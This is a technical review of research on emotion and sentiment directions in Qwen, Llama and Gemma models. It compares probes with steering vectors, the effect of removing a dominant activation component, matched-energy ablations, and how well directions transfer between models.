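In predicting the sentiment of tweets, eight emotion scores based on Reddit comments come within about three points of the whole activation. On sentences from film reviews, the gap is 7 points for the small model and 12 for the larger one. This may be because film critics often judge a plot or a performance without expressing joy, anger or any of the other six emotions.

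The random directions rank tweets much better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.740 and 0.753. Their accuracy understates this because the probe's threshold is in the wrong place. The emotion scores still have much higher AUROCs, at 0.958 and 0.961.

These results show that the emotion directions carry over from Reddit to Twitter and film reviews. Each probe learned how to weigh the eight scores from sentiment labels in its own dataset, so the complete probes were not transferred.

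### A shared component that lowers the cosine

Khan and colleagues also combined the eight directions into a valence direction, the mean of the four pleasant ones minus the mean of the four unpleasant ones. They compared this with a sentiment direction from each sentiment dataset, computed as the mean difference between positive and negative training texts. On TweetEval, the cosine between valence and sentiment was 0.076 in the small model and 0.166 in the larger one. Taken at face value, these figures mean pleasant emotion and positive sentiment have almost nothing in common.

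The researchers then cleaned the emotion directions with Anthropic's procedure, which removes the main directions of variation in neutral text. They used 12,810 neutral comments and took as many directions as were needed to account for half of the variance. One direction was enough, as it accounted for 99.74 per cent of the variance in the small model and 99.12 per cent in the larger one. Removing it from the emotion directions changed the cosines completely.

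| | TweetEval, 0.5B | TweetEval, 3B | SST-2, 0.5B | SST-2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of valence and sentiment, before | 0.076 | 0.166 | 0.041 | 0.232 |
| Cosine of valence and sentiment, after | 0.717 | 0.664 | 0.599 | 0.551 |
| Coverage of sentiment by the emotion space, before | 59.4% | 57.4% | 49.5% | 40.9% |
| Coverage of sentiment by the emotion space, after | 66.9% | 62.9% | 50.2% | 40.5% |

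An example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Let the valence direction be (10, 1) and the sentiment direction (0, 1). Their cosine is 1/√101, or about 0.10. Setting the first coordinate to zero changes the valence direction to (0, 1) and raises the cosine to 1. The two directions have the same second coordinate, but their original cosine is low because the first coordinate accounts for nearly all of the valence direction's length.

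The measured cosines give a rough estimate of how much of the valence direction this component made up. If the sentiment direction contains hardly any of the component, the fraction of the valence direction's length that survives cleaning is the cosine before cleaning divided by the cosine after. On TweetEval, this fraction is 0.11 for the small model and 0.25 for the larger one. The SST-2 cosines give 0.07 and 0.42 for the same valence directions, so the assumption is only approximately right. Still, all four figures imply that the shared component made up more than 80 per cent of the valence direction's squared length.

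A cosine of 0.717 corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees, so the valence and sentiment directions overlap heavily but are not identical. The sentiment direction was not cleaned. Cleaning it could only raise these cosines, because it would shorten the sentiment direction without changing its dot product with the cleaned valence direction.

### Where such a large component could come from

Khan and colleagues don't explain why one component dominates. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the most likely cause. In transformers, a few values in the residual stream are often several orders of magnitude larger than the median. In Llama 2 7B, a short sentence produces roughly 40,000 values at a layer, and at most four of them are this large.

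A few such values can dominate the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that one direction accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variance between tokens in the middle of Qwen2.5 7B. When they left out the 0.8 per cent of tokens with the longest activations in the related Qwen3 8B, the leading direction's share at one layer fell from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent. The two smaller Qwen2.5 models probably behave similarly, although Khan and colleagues measured the variance between comment averages, not between tokens.

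If this explanation is right, the component may largely measure comment length. If one token in each comment has an enormous value, averaging over 5 tokens keeps a fifth of it, while averaging over 20 keeps a twentieth. If comments expressing gratitude tend to be shorter than angry ones, that difference in length would make up a large part of the valence direction. Correlating the component with the number of tokens in each comment would test this.

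Anthropic's researchers left the beginning of each story out of their averages because massive activations often occur there. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied their procedure to Gemma 2 27B, where the cleaning removed only 18 per cent of the emotion vectors' variance. The same cleaning rule can therefore make a small correction in one experiment and replace most of the vector in another. Skipping only the first token would probably not have been enough for Khan and colleagues, because in Qwen2.5 7B the dominant direction still accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variance with that token excluded.

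*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reported similar distortions in older models. In the later layers of several transformers, one to five coordinates caused most of the variation in cosine similarity between words. Removing a single coordinate from a late layer of BERT made the new cosines almost unrelated to the old ones. A low cosine between a probe direction and a steering vector could have the same cause, so it is worth checking for a dominant component before concluding that the two directions represent different things.

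### Why the probes hardly change

Cleaning made the individual emotion directions much better detectors. Averaged over all layers and emotions, their AUROC on held-out comments rose from 0.616 to 0.883 in the small model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger one. But the accuracy of the sentiment probes fell slightly, by less than one point in every case.

A probe with eight scores can cancel the shared component by itself. For example, if the direction for joy is (10, 1, 0) and the direction for anger is (10, 0, 1), each score depends mostly on the first coordinate. Subtracting the anger score from the joy score gives the score along (0, 1, −1), which doesn't depend on the first coordinate.

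Cleaning also leaves most of the space spanned by all eight emotion directions unchanged. The directions add up to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. At least six of those dimensions consist of combinations in which the shared component cancels, and cleaning does not change these combinations. A probe can therefore learn nearly the same classifier from the emotion space before or after cleaning.

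This also explains the coverage figures in the table. Coverage is the share of the sentiment direction's squared length that lies inside the emotion space. A random seven-dimensional space would cover about 7/896, or 0.8 per cent, in the small model and 0.3 per cent in the larger one. The emotion space covers 40 to 67 per cent, and cleaning changes coverage much less than it changes the cosine.

The square root of the coverage is the highest cosine that any direction in the space can have with the sentiment direction. For the small model on tweets, that is 0.77 before cleaning. The original emotion space therefore contained a direction close to sentiment, even though the valence direction had a cosine of only 0.076 with the sentiment direction. Coverage compares a whole subspace with a direction, so it is much less sensitive to one dominant component than a cosine between two single directions.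 But it doesn't show which direction in the subspace to steer with.

### Steering the model's verdict

Khan and colleagues asked the models whether a text was positive or negative and measured the margin, which is the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative". They then added a direction to the activation at every token of the text, subtracted it in a second run, and took half the difference between the two margins. Unlike most of the steering experiments described so far, this one changes how the model judges somebody else's text instead of the tone of its own writing. The table gives the results with the direction scaled to 5 per cent of each activation's length.

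| Direction | TweetEval, 0.5B | TweetEval, 3B | SST-2, 0.5B | SST-2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence, before cleaning | 0.112 | 0.276 | 0.101 | 0.342 |
| Valence, cleaned | 0.393 | 1.214 | 0.799 | 1.208 |
| Sentiment | 0.398 | 1.305 | 1.185 | 2.326 |
| Random, median of 50 | 0.057 | 0.136 | 0.042 | 0.140 |
| Random, strongest of 50 | 0.187 | 0.590 | 0.219 | 0.473 |

An increase of 1.214 multiplies the odds of "positive" over "negative" by about 3.4. The cleaned valence direction has a stronger effect than all 50 random directions in every column. A random direction would do this about once in 51 attempts. Before cleaning, the valence direction has about 2 to 2.4 times the effect of the median random direction, but its effect never exceeds that of the strongest one.

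The shared component can also explain this weakness. Every push has the same length, so when a direction consists mostly of the shared component, most of the push is along that component. If that component doesn't affect the verdict, the effect before cleaning divided by the effect after cleaning again equals the fraction of the direction's length that remains after cleaning. The steering results put this fraction between 0.13 and 0.28, within the 0.07 to 0.42 range from the cosines. An experimenter who tested only the uncleaned direction might have concluded that these models can't be steered with emotion.

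The sentiment direction has the largest effect throughout. On SST-2, valence has only 67 and 52 per cent of its effect, but on tweets the gap is tiny. In the small model, cleaned valence has 99 per cent of the effect of sentiment on tweets, although the two directions are 44 degrees apart. For small pushes, a direction's effect depends on its angle to the direction that changes the verdict fastest. Two directions with equal effects must be at equal angles to that direction, so these two are each at least 22 degrees away from it. Neither the emotion data nor the sentiment labels therefore gave the best direction for steering.

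All eight cleaned emotion directions shifted the models' sentiment judgments as expected. On tweets, joy raised the margin by 0.370 in the small model and 1.072 in the larger one, while sadness lowered it by 0.395 and 0.819. Since the models could only answer "positive" or "negative", this test can't distinguish a direction for sadness from one for unpleasantness.

### Ablation with matched energy

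Khan and colleagues tested whether the models rely on the emotion directions by removing all seven dimensions of the uncleaned emotion space from the tokens of each text. Accuracy on 600 tweets fell by 9.33 points in the small model and 9.67 in the larger one. Removing seven random dimensions lowered it by only 0.78 and 0.46 points.

This comparison isn't fair, because the emotion space contains more of the activation than the random spaces do. Removing it reduced the squared length of a token's activation by an average of 4.66 per cent in the small model and 8.10 per cent in the larger one, while removing the random spaces reduced it by 0.77 and 0.35 per cent.

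The researchers therefore matched the energy of the two interventions, meaning the squared length of the change divided by the squared length of the activation. Instead of removing the whole emotion component, they removed a fraction β of it:

h − β × (component of h in the emotion space)

The energy of this change is β² times that of full removal. For each text, they chose β without using the sentiment labels, so that the change had the same energy as removing a random space. The averages above imply a typical β of √(0.77/4.66), or 0.41, in the small model and 0.21 in the larger one, so the test measures the harm from removing a modest part of the emotion component.

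| | TweetEval, 0.5B | TweetEval, 3B | SST-2, 0.5B | SST-2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from full removal | 9.33 points | 9.67 points | 1.50 points | 4.17 points |
| Excess loss over random removal, matched energy | 2.39 points | 1.10 points | 0.66 points | 0.57 points |
| p-value, corrected for eight comparisons | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.298 | 0.110 |

With 600 tweets, an excess loss of 2.39 points is about 14 tweets, and 1.10 points is about 7. The cleaned space gives similar results, 2.23 and 1.19 points. All four TweetEval effects are statistically significant after correction for testing eight effects, but stricter confidence intervals exclude zero only for the small model. None of the four SST-2 effects is significant. The researchers had looked at these 600 tweets in earlier experiments, and they rightly call the analysis exploratory.

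The two rows for SST-2 come from different sets of 600 sentences. Before any ablation, the larger model scored 91.00 per cent on one set and 81.67 on the other, with the same prompt. Khan and colleagues found the same gap in larger samples, so the sizes of the two losses aren't directly comparable.

Full removal on SST-2 also supports the need for cleaning. In the larger model, removing the original emotion space lowered the score by 4.17 points, while removing the cleaned one lowered it by 0.33. The two spaces overlap in at least six of their seven dimensions, so most of the damage probably came from removing the shared component that cleaning takes out, and had little to do with emotion.

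The emotion space covers about 60 per cent of the sentiment direction, so ablating it also removes much of any sentiment information along that direction. Even on tweets, then, the ablation doesn't show that the models use emotion to judge sentiment. A further test could first remove the sentiment direction from the emotion space and ablate only what is left. If accuracy still fell by more than in a matched control, the models would be using something about emotion beyond whether it is positive or negative.

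The controls are another weakness. Khan and colleagues used only isotropic random directions (equally likely to point anywhere), which are a lenient comparison. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how much this matters for a vector that makes Qwen3 14B less inclined to agree with a user's mistakes. They scaled every direction to change the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The vector's effect was 4.23. The threshold for the strongest 5 per cent was 2.35 among isotropic directions and 3.84 among random directions within the eight components along which the activations vary most.

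Luo and colleagues also recomputed the vector many times after randomly swapping the positive and negative examples within pairs. With this control, the threshold was 4.12, and the original vector narrowly failed the test. The control may be too strict, since a quarter of the recomputed directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the original vector. A reasonable intermediate control for Khan and colleagues would be to compute eight directions from comments on eight topics and ablate those at matched energy.

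### From tweets and film sentences to Amazon reviews

Emotion scores might also help correct a model's sentiment predictions. Khan and colleagues trained classifiers on 14,186 labelled texts from SST-2 or TweetEval, using the model's margin and the eight emotion scores. They compared these with classifiers that received only the margin and could therefore do little more than move the cut-off between positive and negative. They then froze everything, including the prompt and the cut-off, and applied the classifiers to 20,000 Amazon reviews, half of them positive.

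| Trained on | Model | Own dataset, margin only | Own dataset, with emotion scores | Amazon, uncorrected | Amazon, margin only | Amazon, with emotion scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.5B | 89.14% | 90.18% | 92.24% | 92.05% | 93.63% |
| SST-2 | 3B | 91.34% | 91.44% | 94.13% | 95.86% | 95.90% |
| TweetEval | 0.5B | 85.88% | 92.14% | 92.13% | 92.13% | 92.65% |
| TweetEval | 3B | 92.48% | 94.03% | 94.67% | 95.78% | 95.48% |

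All four classifiers with emotion scores beat the uncorrected model on Amazon, by 0.52 to 1.77 points. The results are mixed against the margin-only classifiers, which are the fairer comparison. Adding emotion scores raised the small model's accuracy by 1.58 and 0.52 points. In the larger model, they made no clear difference after training on SST-2 and lowered accuracy by 0.30 points after training on tweets.

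The largest gain, for the small model on tweets, also shrank the most. The emotion scores removed 44 per cent of the margin-only classifier's errors on tweets, but the same classifier removed only 7 per cent on Amazon. Even that gain may not come from emotion, because classifiers that used random directions instead averaged 92.24 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.35 points. Training on film sentences worked better on Amazon, where the scores removed about 20 per cent of the errors, compared with 10 per cent on SST-2, perhaps because film and product reviews have more in common with each other than with tweets.

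For the larger model, most of the improvement comes from moving the cut-off. On SST-2, this raised accuracy from 80.96 to 91.34 per cent, so the model had been heavily favouring one answer. On Amazon, the SST-2 classifier with emotion scores was more accurate than the uncorrected model but no better at ranking reviews from negative to positive (AUROC 0.9874 compared with 0.9888).

Every classifier in this test received the margin, which alone is at least about 92 per cent accurate on Amazon reviews. The experiment therefore does not show how well the eight emotion scores would classify those reviews on their own. It also covers only two models from one family. An emotion score that adds nothing to the prediction of a model with three billion parameters is unlikely to help a much larger one.

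### A valence axis from nine emotions

Khan and colleagues built on an experiment in *Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026), which derived a valence direction without training on sentiment labels. Radwan collected about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, averaged their last-token activations by category, and took the direction along which the nine averages varied most. On SST-2, this direction had an AUROC of 0.772 in Llama 3 8B and 0.787 in Qwen3 8B. With only the nine emotion words in place of the passages, the AUROC in Llama was 0.5, the same as guessing.

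Radwan reports that these scores are 93 and 94 per cent of what a probe trained on sentiment labels achieves. But the trained probes are surprisingly weak. The one for Llama has an AUROC of 0.828, whereas a probe on the whole activation reached 0.959 in the small Qwen model that Khan and colleagues used. Radwan also used SST-2 labels to choose the layer, so the method still depends partly on sentiment labels.

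Ablating the direction appears to have a large effect. Radwan removed it from every token at every layer and measured how well a classifier could still tell positive sentences from negative ones.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.96% | 82.45% | 0.15 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.40% | 68.58% | 0.88 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.61% | 50.46% | 0.08 points |

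However, the classifier is a separate logistic regression trained on the unmodified model's activations, and Radwan didn't test how the model itself labels the sentences. Removing a direction at every layer may shift all later activations in the same way. The classifier could then give nearly every sentence the same label and score about 50 per cent, even if the activations still separated positive from negative perfectly. Retraining the classifier on the altered activations would show whether the sentiment information is gone.

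Comparison with random directions can't rule out general damage either. When Delisle and Tan held the dominant component of Qwen2.5 7B at its average value, the model's prediction error on ordinary text (cross-entropy) rose from 2.58 to 8.44, but doing the same to a random direction left it at 2.59. The model thus depends on some directions to predict text in general, and removing one would also harm sentiment classification. Radwan used only three random directions per model, so the claim that the largest effect is 196 standard deviations above chance means little. A better check would measure whether removing the valence direction harms sentiment classification more than other tasks.

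In Radwan's steering experiments, adding the direction changed output sentiment in Llama and Mistral models but had no detectable effect in Qwen and Gemma models. Radwan concludes that whether valence can be steered depends on the model family. Khan and colleagues' cleaned valence direction did change the verdicts of two Qwen models, though a verdict on a given text is easier to shift than free writing. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) also found that steering with the mean difference between good and bad news changed the emotional leaning of two other small Qwen models on neutral prompts.

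Radwan used the same steering multipliers, from −2 to 2, for all models. If the steering vector had a fixed length, the changes could have been far too small for models with long activations. Repeating the experiment with changes scaled to the activation's length, and with any dominant component removed, would show whether Qwen really differs from Llama.

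## Reviews again: the best probe against the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker computed a range of directions from the same Yelp reviews and tested them both as detectors and as steering vectors. In all three of their models, the direction that detected sentiment best was not the one that steered it best. They found the same for truthfulness, which they measured with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

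### Why a good detector can be a poor push

A direction w separates two classes well if their average scores lie far apart compared with the spread of scores within each class. Write Δμ for the mean difference and Σ for the within-class covariance, a table of how much each coordinate varies among texts of the same class and how the coordinates vary together. The separation in standard deviations is then

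(w·Δμ) / √(wᵀΣw)

and the direction that makes it as large as possible is the Fisher discriminant:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

If the coordinates vary independently, the discriminant is the mean difference with each coordinate divided by that coordinate's variance. For example, if the mean difference is (3, 1) and the variances are 9 and 0.1, the discriminant is (3/9, 1/0.1), or about (0.33, 10).

| Direction | Separation | AUROC, if the classes are normally distributed |
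|---|---|---|
| Discriminant, (0.33, 10) | 3.3 standard deviations | 0.99 |
| Mean difference, (3, 1) | 1.1 standard deviations | 0.78 |

The cosine between the two directions is 0.35, an angle of 70 degrees. The discriminant gives almost no weight to the coordinate on which the classes differ most, as with food in the made-up Yelp example. Steering with the discriminant would therefore leave out most of the difference between an average negative text and an average positive one.

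Researchers in brain imaging have the same problem when they interpret a classifier's weights. Sadeghi and Becker use a formula published by Haufe and colleagues in 2014, which converts a probe's weights into the pattern of activation that goes with a high score. The pattern is Σₕw, where Σₕ is the covariance over all texts, both classes together. With equally large classes, Σₕ is Σ + ¼ΔμΔμᵀ, so for the discriminant

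Σₕw = Δμ + ¼(Δμ·w)Δμ = (1 + ¼Δμ·w)Δμ

In the example, Δμ·w is 11 and the pattern is 3.75 × (3, 1). The formula recovers the direction of the mean difference from the discriminant, but not its length.

A probe can even give weight to a coordinate that has nothing to do with the property. Suppose one coordinate records sentiment plus review length, and another records only length. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). If positive and negative reviews are equally long on average, the mean difference is (1, 0). The negative weight removes length from the score and doesn't mean that positive reviews are shorter. But adding (1, −1) to an activation also lowers the length coordinate, and later layers may respond to that.

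Haufe and colleagues' formula describes how the texts differ, not how the later layers respond. Let g again be the direction in which a small push changes the output fastest, and let F be a table like Σ that records how much pushes in different directions disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text. The direction with the largest effect for a given disturbance is then F⁻¹g. This has the same form as the discriminant, but F and g come from the model's later layers, while Σ and Δμ come from the activations of labelled texts. Neither the discriminant nor the mean difference has to be close to F⁻¹g, so only an experiment can show which is the better choice for steering.

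### Earlier comparisons of two directions

Earlier studies of this question compared two fixed directions, mostly for truthfulness. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on each attention head of a LLaMA model to tell true from false answers. They then steered the heads whose probes were most accurate, using either the probes' weights or the mean differences. They note that adding a probe's weights is equivalent to a gradient step that raises the probe's estimate that the answer is true. For a push of a given length, this direction raises the probe's score the most, so an experimenter who judged steering by that score would always prefer the weights, even though the model's answer may depend on something else.

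Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give a geometric reason to prefer the mean difference. Suppose that truth and another property have directions that are not perpendicular. If the statements vary in the other property regardless of whether they are true, a logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce the interference. The mean difference stays on the truth direction, because the other property averages out. They tested simple statements, such as "The city of Hanoi is in Poland", on Llama 2 models. Mean differences transferred to new datasets as well as other probes did, and influenced the models' output more.

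Marks and Tegmark recommend multiplying by the inverse covariance, which gives the discriminant, when a probe will be used on the same kind of data it came from. They leave the correction out for other data, where the unwanted properties may vary differently.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods, provides a third comparison. According to Sadeghi and Becker, it found that a trained probe and the mean difference can detect a property equally well but have different effects when added to the activations.

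An experimenter who tests only two directions can't tell whether one in between would work better. At a given steering strength, one direction may also do better merely because it disturbs the model more. Li and colleagues tracked this disturbance by measuring how much steering changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

### A range of directions at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker cover the range between the discriminant and the mean difference with one formula:

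w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length one

Here I is the identity matrix, so the formula adds λ to the variance of every direction. If λ is small, the formula divides by the measured variances, as the discriminant does. If λ is very large, the measured variances hardly matter and w(λ) approaches the mean difference. In the example above, λ = 0.9 gives (0.30, 1.0), which has a cosine of 0.58 with the mean difference and an AUROC of 0.92. Because activations are much larger in some models than others, the researchers measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate.

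Adding λ also makes the calculation possible with limited data. The directions come from half of the 2,000 Yelp reviews, and the deviations of 1,000 reviews from their class averages span at most 998 dimensions. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, that leaves more than 3,000 directions along which reviews of the same class appear not to vary. When λ is close to zero, the formula relies on those directions and separates the 1,000 reviews perfectly, but largely by fitting noise. The low end of the range therefore gives an overfitted probe rather than the true discriminant.

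To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each one until its side effect reached the same size. They measured the side effect on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, which is zero if the probabilities don't change. They set the target divergence between 0.0013 and 0.0028, depending on the model and the property. This is a small change, comparable to shifting an even choice between two words to about 53 to 47.

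The probe read the last token of the first 120 words of a review. To test steering, the researchers gave the model the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured how the odds of eight positive next words, such as "great", changed relative to eight negative ones. For truthfulness, they measured the change in the margin between the log-likelihoods of the true answer and the most likely false one. All directions came from a layer a little before the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

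### The best probes and the best steering directions

Where the table gives a range of λ, all results in that range are within one standard error of the best. The last column gives the steering effect at λ = τ, which is at or near the best probe, as a share of the mean difference's effect.

| Property | Model | Best AUROC | λ for the best probe | λ for the best steering | Steering effect at τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
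| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 76% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 79% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% |
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% |

The best steering direction is always closer to the mean difference than the best probe is, and the two ranges never overlap. The mean difference has an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89, which makes it a much worse detector than the best probe. The order of the results didn't depend on the exact side-effect budget. When Sadeghi and Becker reread the curves at a quarter to four times that budget, steering was still best at 3τ or beyond.

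At the probe end of the range, the direction's cosine with the mean difference is between 0.25 and 0.46, which corresponds to an angle of 63 to 76 degrees. This is far above the value expected for two random directions, but 79 to 94 per cent of the direction's squared length is still perpendicular to the mean difference. In the film-review template of Tigges and colleagues, where little besides sentiment varied, the cosine was 0.991.

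These angles largely explain the results for truthfulness. If the model's answers respond only to the part of a push along the mean difference, a direction's effect is the strength of the push times the direction's cosine with the mean difference. Directions at the probe end disturb neutral text less, so the budget allows pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, but that doesn't make up for such low cosines. At λ = τ, the predicted effect is 38 per cent of the mean difference's effect in Llama and 33 per cent in Qwen. The measured effects were lower, at 21 and 25 per cent. Across the whole range of directions, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was between 0.91 and 1.00 for both properties.

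### Why sentiment looked like an exception

For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, with 0.99 to 1.11 times its effect. (The effects at τ in the table are lower for Llama and Qwen because their best probe is at 3τ.) A direction partway between the two did better than either. Sadeghi and Becker chose it using half of the held-out reviews, and on the other half its effect was 27 to 56 per cent larger than that of the mean difference.

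The simple prediction from the cosine also fails here. At 100τ, the predicted effect is 1.12 times the mean difference's effect in Llama and 1.19 times in Qwen, but the measured values were 1.29 and 1.51. Some of the component perpendicular to the mean difference must therefore have steered sentiment too.

However, the probe and the steering test used different texts. The directions came from the end of a 120-word passage, while steering began after the words "the experience was", where the model was about to generate a verdict. The mean difference between positive and negative reviews may differ between those two positions. As a control, the researchers also computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, at the token where steering began.

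| Sentiment | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ for the best probe, matched texts | 32τ | 3τ to 10τ | 3τ |
| λ for the best steering, matched texts | 100τ to 316τ | 32τ to 316τ | 10τ to mean difference |
| Steering effect at τ, original texts | 76% | 79% | 100% |
| Steering effect at τ, matched texts | 22% | 34% | 54% |
| Effect of the chosen intermediate direction, original texts | 131% | 156% | 127% |
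| Effect of the chosen intermediate direction, matched texts | 103% | 131% | 99% |

The advantage of an intermediate direction disappears in Llama and Gemma and shrinks in Qwen. The best probe still lies further from the mean difference than the best steering direction does, as it did for truthfulness with matched texts, and this separation is the study's most robust result.

The effect at τ fell to between 22 and 54 per cent, which somewhat exaggerates how poorly the best probe steers with matched texts. In Llama the best probe moved from 3τ to 32τ, much closer to the mean difference, so the figure for τ no longer applies to it.

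The mean difference itself may have improved in Llama. The raw effects aren't comparable because the budgets changed with the texts, but for small pushes the effect grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so we can divide each effect by that square root. By this measure, the mean difference became about 1.7 times as effective in Llama, 1.1 times in Gemma and 0.8 times in Qwen, the one model where the intermediate direction kept a clear advantage. This rough calculation on three models suggests that the original advantage arose partly because the researchers had computed the mean difference at the wrong place in the text.

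Matching the texts has its own drawback, because at the last token of "Overall, the experience was" the model is preparing its next word. A direction computed there may represent the word "great" as much as the review's sentiment. The same doubt applies to Maheswaran and Desarkar's emotion directions, which were read just before the model named an emotion. The control also shortened the reviews to 24 words, which lowered the best AUROC by 0.014 to 0.025. Computing the directions from full reviews followed by the closing phrase would separate the effects of length and position.

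### A poor detector that steers in Gemma

Gemma's mean differences for sentiment and truthfulness have AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.60, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, yet both steer the model's output. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of the mean difference that neither separates the classes nor affects the output, much like the component that Khan and colleagues removed from their emotion directions.

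Such a component harms detection more than steering. In detection, it adds noise to every score, and a larger multiplier doesn't help because it scales the noise too. In steering, the component is inert and only takes up some of the length of the push, so the experimenter can compensate by pushing harder. This is possible when the side effect is held fixed, provided the component has little effect on neutral text. If the length were held fixed instead, as in the experiments of Khan and colleagues, the same direction would look much weaker.

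How well a vector classifies is therefore not a reliable guide to how well it steers. The best probe for truthfulness in Llama has an AUROC of 0.96, but at λ = τ its steering effect is about a fifth of that of the mean difference.

### Probing and steering at other layers

Sadeghi and Becker repeated both tests for sentiment and truthfulness in three models, at ten depths in each, with six directions instead of 14. In 59 of the 60 comparisons, the best steering directions lay further towards the mean difference than the best probes did, though in four of these the ranges overlapped. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. The 60 results are not independent, because they include neighbouring layers of the same model.

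The table shows selected layers of Llama. The sentiment effect is the change in the log-odds of positive words, and the truthfulness effect is the change in the answer margin, so the two columns have different units.

| Layer | Sentiment, best AUROC | Sentiment, effect of mean difference | Truthfulness, best AUROC | Truthfulness, effect of mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.915 | 0.071 | 0.886 | −0.016 |
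| 8 | 0.957 | 0.228 | 0.931 | 0.309 |
| 10 | 0.971 | 0.300 | 0.946 | 0.455 |
| 14 | 0.980 | 0.849 | 0.960 | 0.333 |
| 20 | 0.970 | 1.097 | 0.948 | 0.065 |
| 28 | 0.964 | 1.135 | 0.937 | 0.011 |

Probe accuracy is a poor guide to where steering will work. At layer 28, a probe still detects true answers very well, but steering towards them has almost no effect. The steering budget there was nearly five times that at layer 14, so a smaller push can't explain the weak effect. The model may have already used the information in earlier layers. Sentiment steering, however, is still strong at layer 28.

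With the original texts, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference for sentiment by at least 23 per cent at every layer where the mean difference steered. Matching the texts removed most of this advantage at the main layer, so it may not hold at the others. The researchers also tried rotating activations towards a direction instead of adding it. Rotation could reach the chosen side effect in four of six cases, and in those four the best steering direction was again nearer to the mean difference than the best probe. For sentiment, rotation could reach it only in Gemma.

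### Closed-form directions and trained probes

All the directions in these tests come from the formula w(λ), not from training a logistic regression. Logistic regression has the same direction as the discriminant if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and the data is unlimited. With fewer texts than coordinates, a weakly penalised logistic regression approaches the direction with the widest gap between the two classes in the training data, which may be outside the range that Sadeghi and Becker tested.

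The penalty on large weights probably matters a great deal, and it may have turned Choi and Weber's joy and anger probe towards the mean difference. Two researchers could therefore train probes on the same reviews with similar accuracy but get different steering results because one used a stronger penalty. Varying the penalty and measuring both AUROC and the steering effect at a fixed level of side effects would show whether the results carry over to the probes that most studies use.

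The steering test is also narrow, because it measures the odds of 16 words at one position and includes no free writing. A direction that causes little disruption to Wikipedia sentences may still disrupt a review, and the study doesn't show which direction produces the most convincing positive review over several paragraphs.

### The causal inner product and the ordinary cosine

The example with variances 9 and 0.1 shows how much the cosine between a probe and the mean difference can depend on the coordinates, as Park and colleagues warned. Dividing each coordinate of the activations by its standard deviation changes the mean difference from (3, 1) to (1, 3.16). To compensate, the probe's weights change from (0.33, 10) to (1, 3.16). The cosine rises from 0.35 to 1, although the probe classifies every text as before.

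This works for any covariance. If we measure angles with the inner product uᵀΣ⁻¹v instead of u·v, the inner product of the mean difference with an activation is the discriminant's score. The mean difference is then both the steering vector and the best probe. The causal inner product of Park and colleagues also unites the two roles, but they define it by how a model's last layer produces words rather than by the spread of activations in a set of labelled reviews. The two inner products may differ, and perhaps neither suits a middle layer of Llama.

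A low ordinary cosine therefore doesn't show that a model has separate representations of sentiment for reading and writing. It does matter for steering with a probe's weights, because the model adds them to the activations in its actual coordinates. If the later layers compensate for such a rescaling, adding the mean difference still has the same effect on the output, but the effect of adding a probe's weights can change because the weights scale inversely with the activations.

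The comparison at a fixed side effect partly avoids the problem, since it measures effects on the output instead of lengths and angles. But the formula for the range depends on the coordinates, because λ adds the same variance to every direction. Rescaling the coordinates would therefore change the intermediate directions. So the finding that steering works best near the mean difference is easier to interpret than the exact λ at which it works best.

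### Carrying probes and steering vectors to another model

Different models have different coordinates, so moving directions between them puts this distinction to practical use. Sadeghi and Becker ran pairs of models on the same 12,800 neutral texts and fitted a linear map M that predicts model B's activations from model A's, and a reverse map R from B to A. If adding δ changes A's activation, the corresponding change in B is Mδ, which gives the rule for steering vectors. A probe gives a score instead of a change. Replacing A's activation with its prediction from B gives

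w·h(A) ≈ w·(R h(B)) + constant = (Rᵀw)·h(B) + constant

so the transferred probe is Rᵀw. For instance, if B stores the same quantity as A at ten times the size, a steering vector has to become ten times as long, while a probe's weight has to shrink to a tenth.

The table shows the transferred direction's performance as a share of the performance of model B's own direction. For probes, this is the share of the AUROC above 0.5 that it retained, and for steering, it is the share of the mean difference's effect.

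| From | To | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Qwen | 89% | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| Llama | Gemma | 86% | 72% | 89% | 44% |
| Qwen | Llama | 91% | 65% | 83% | 54% |
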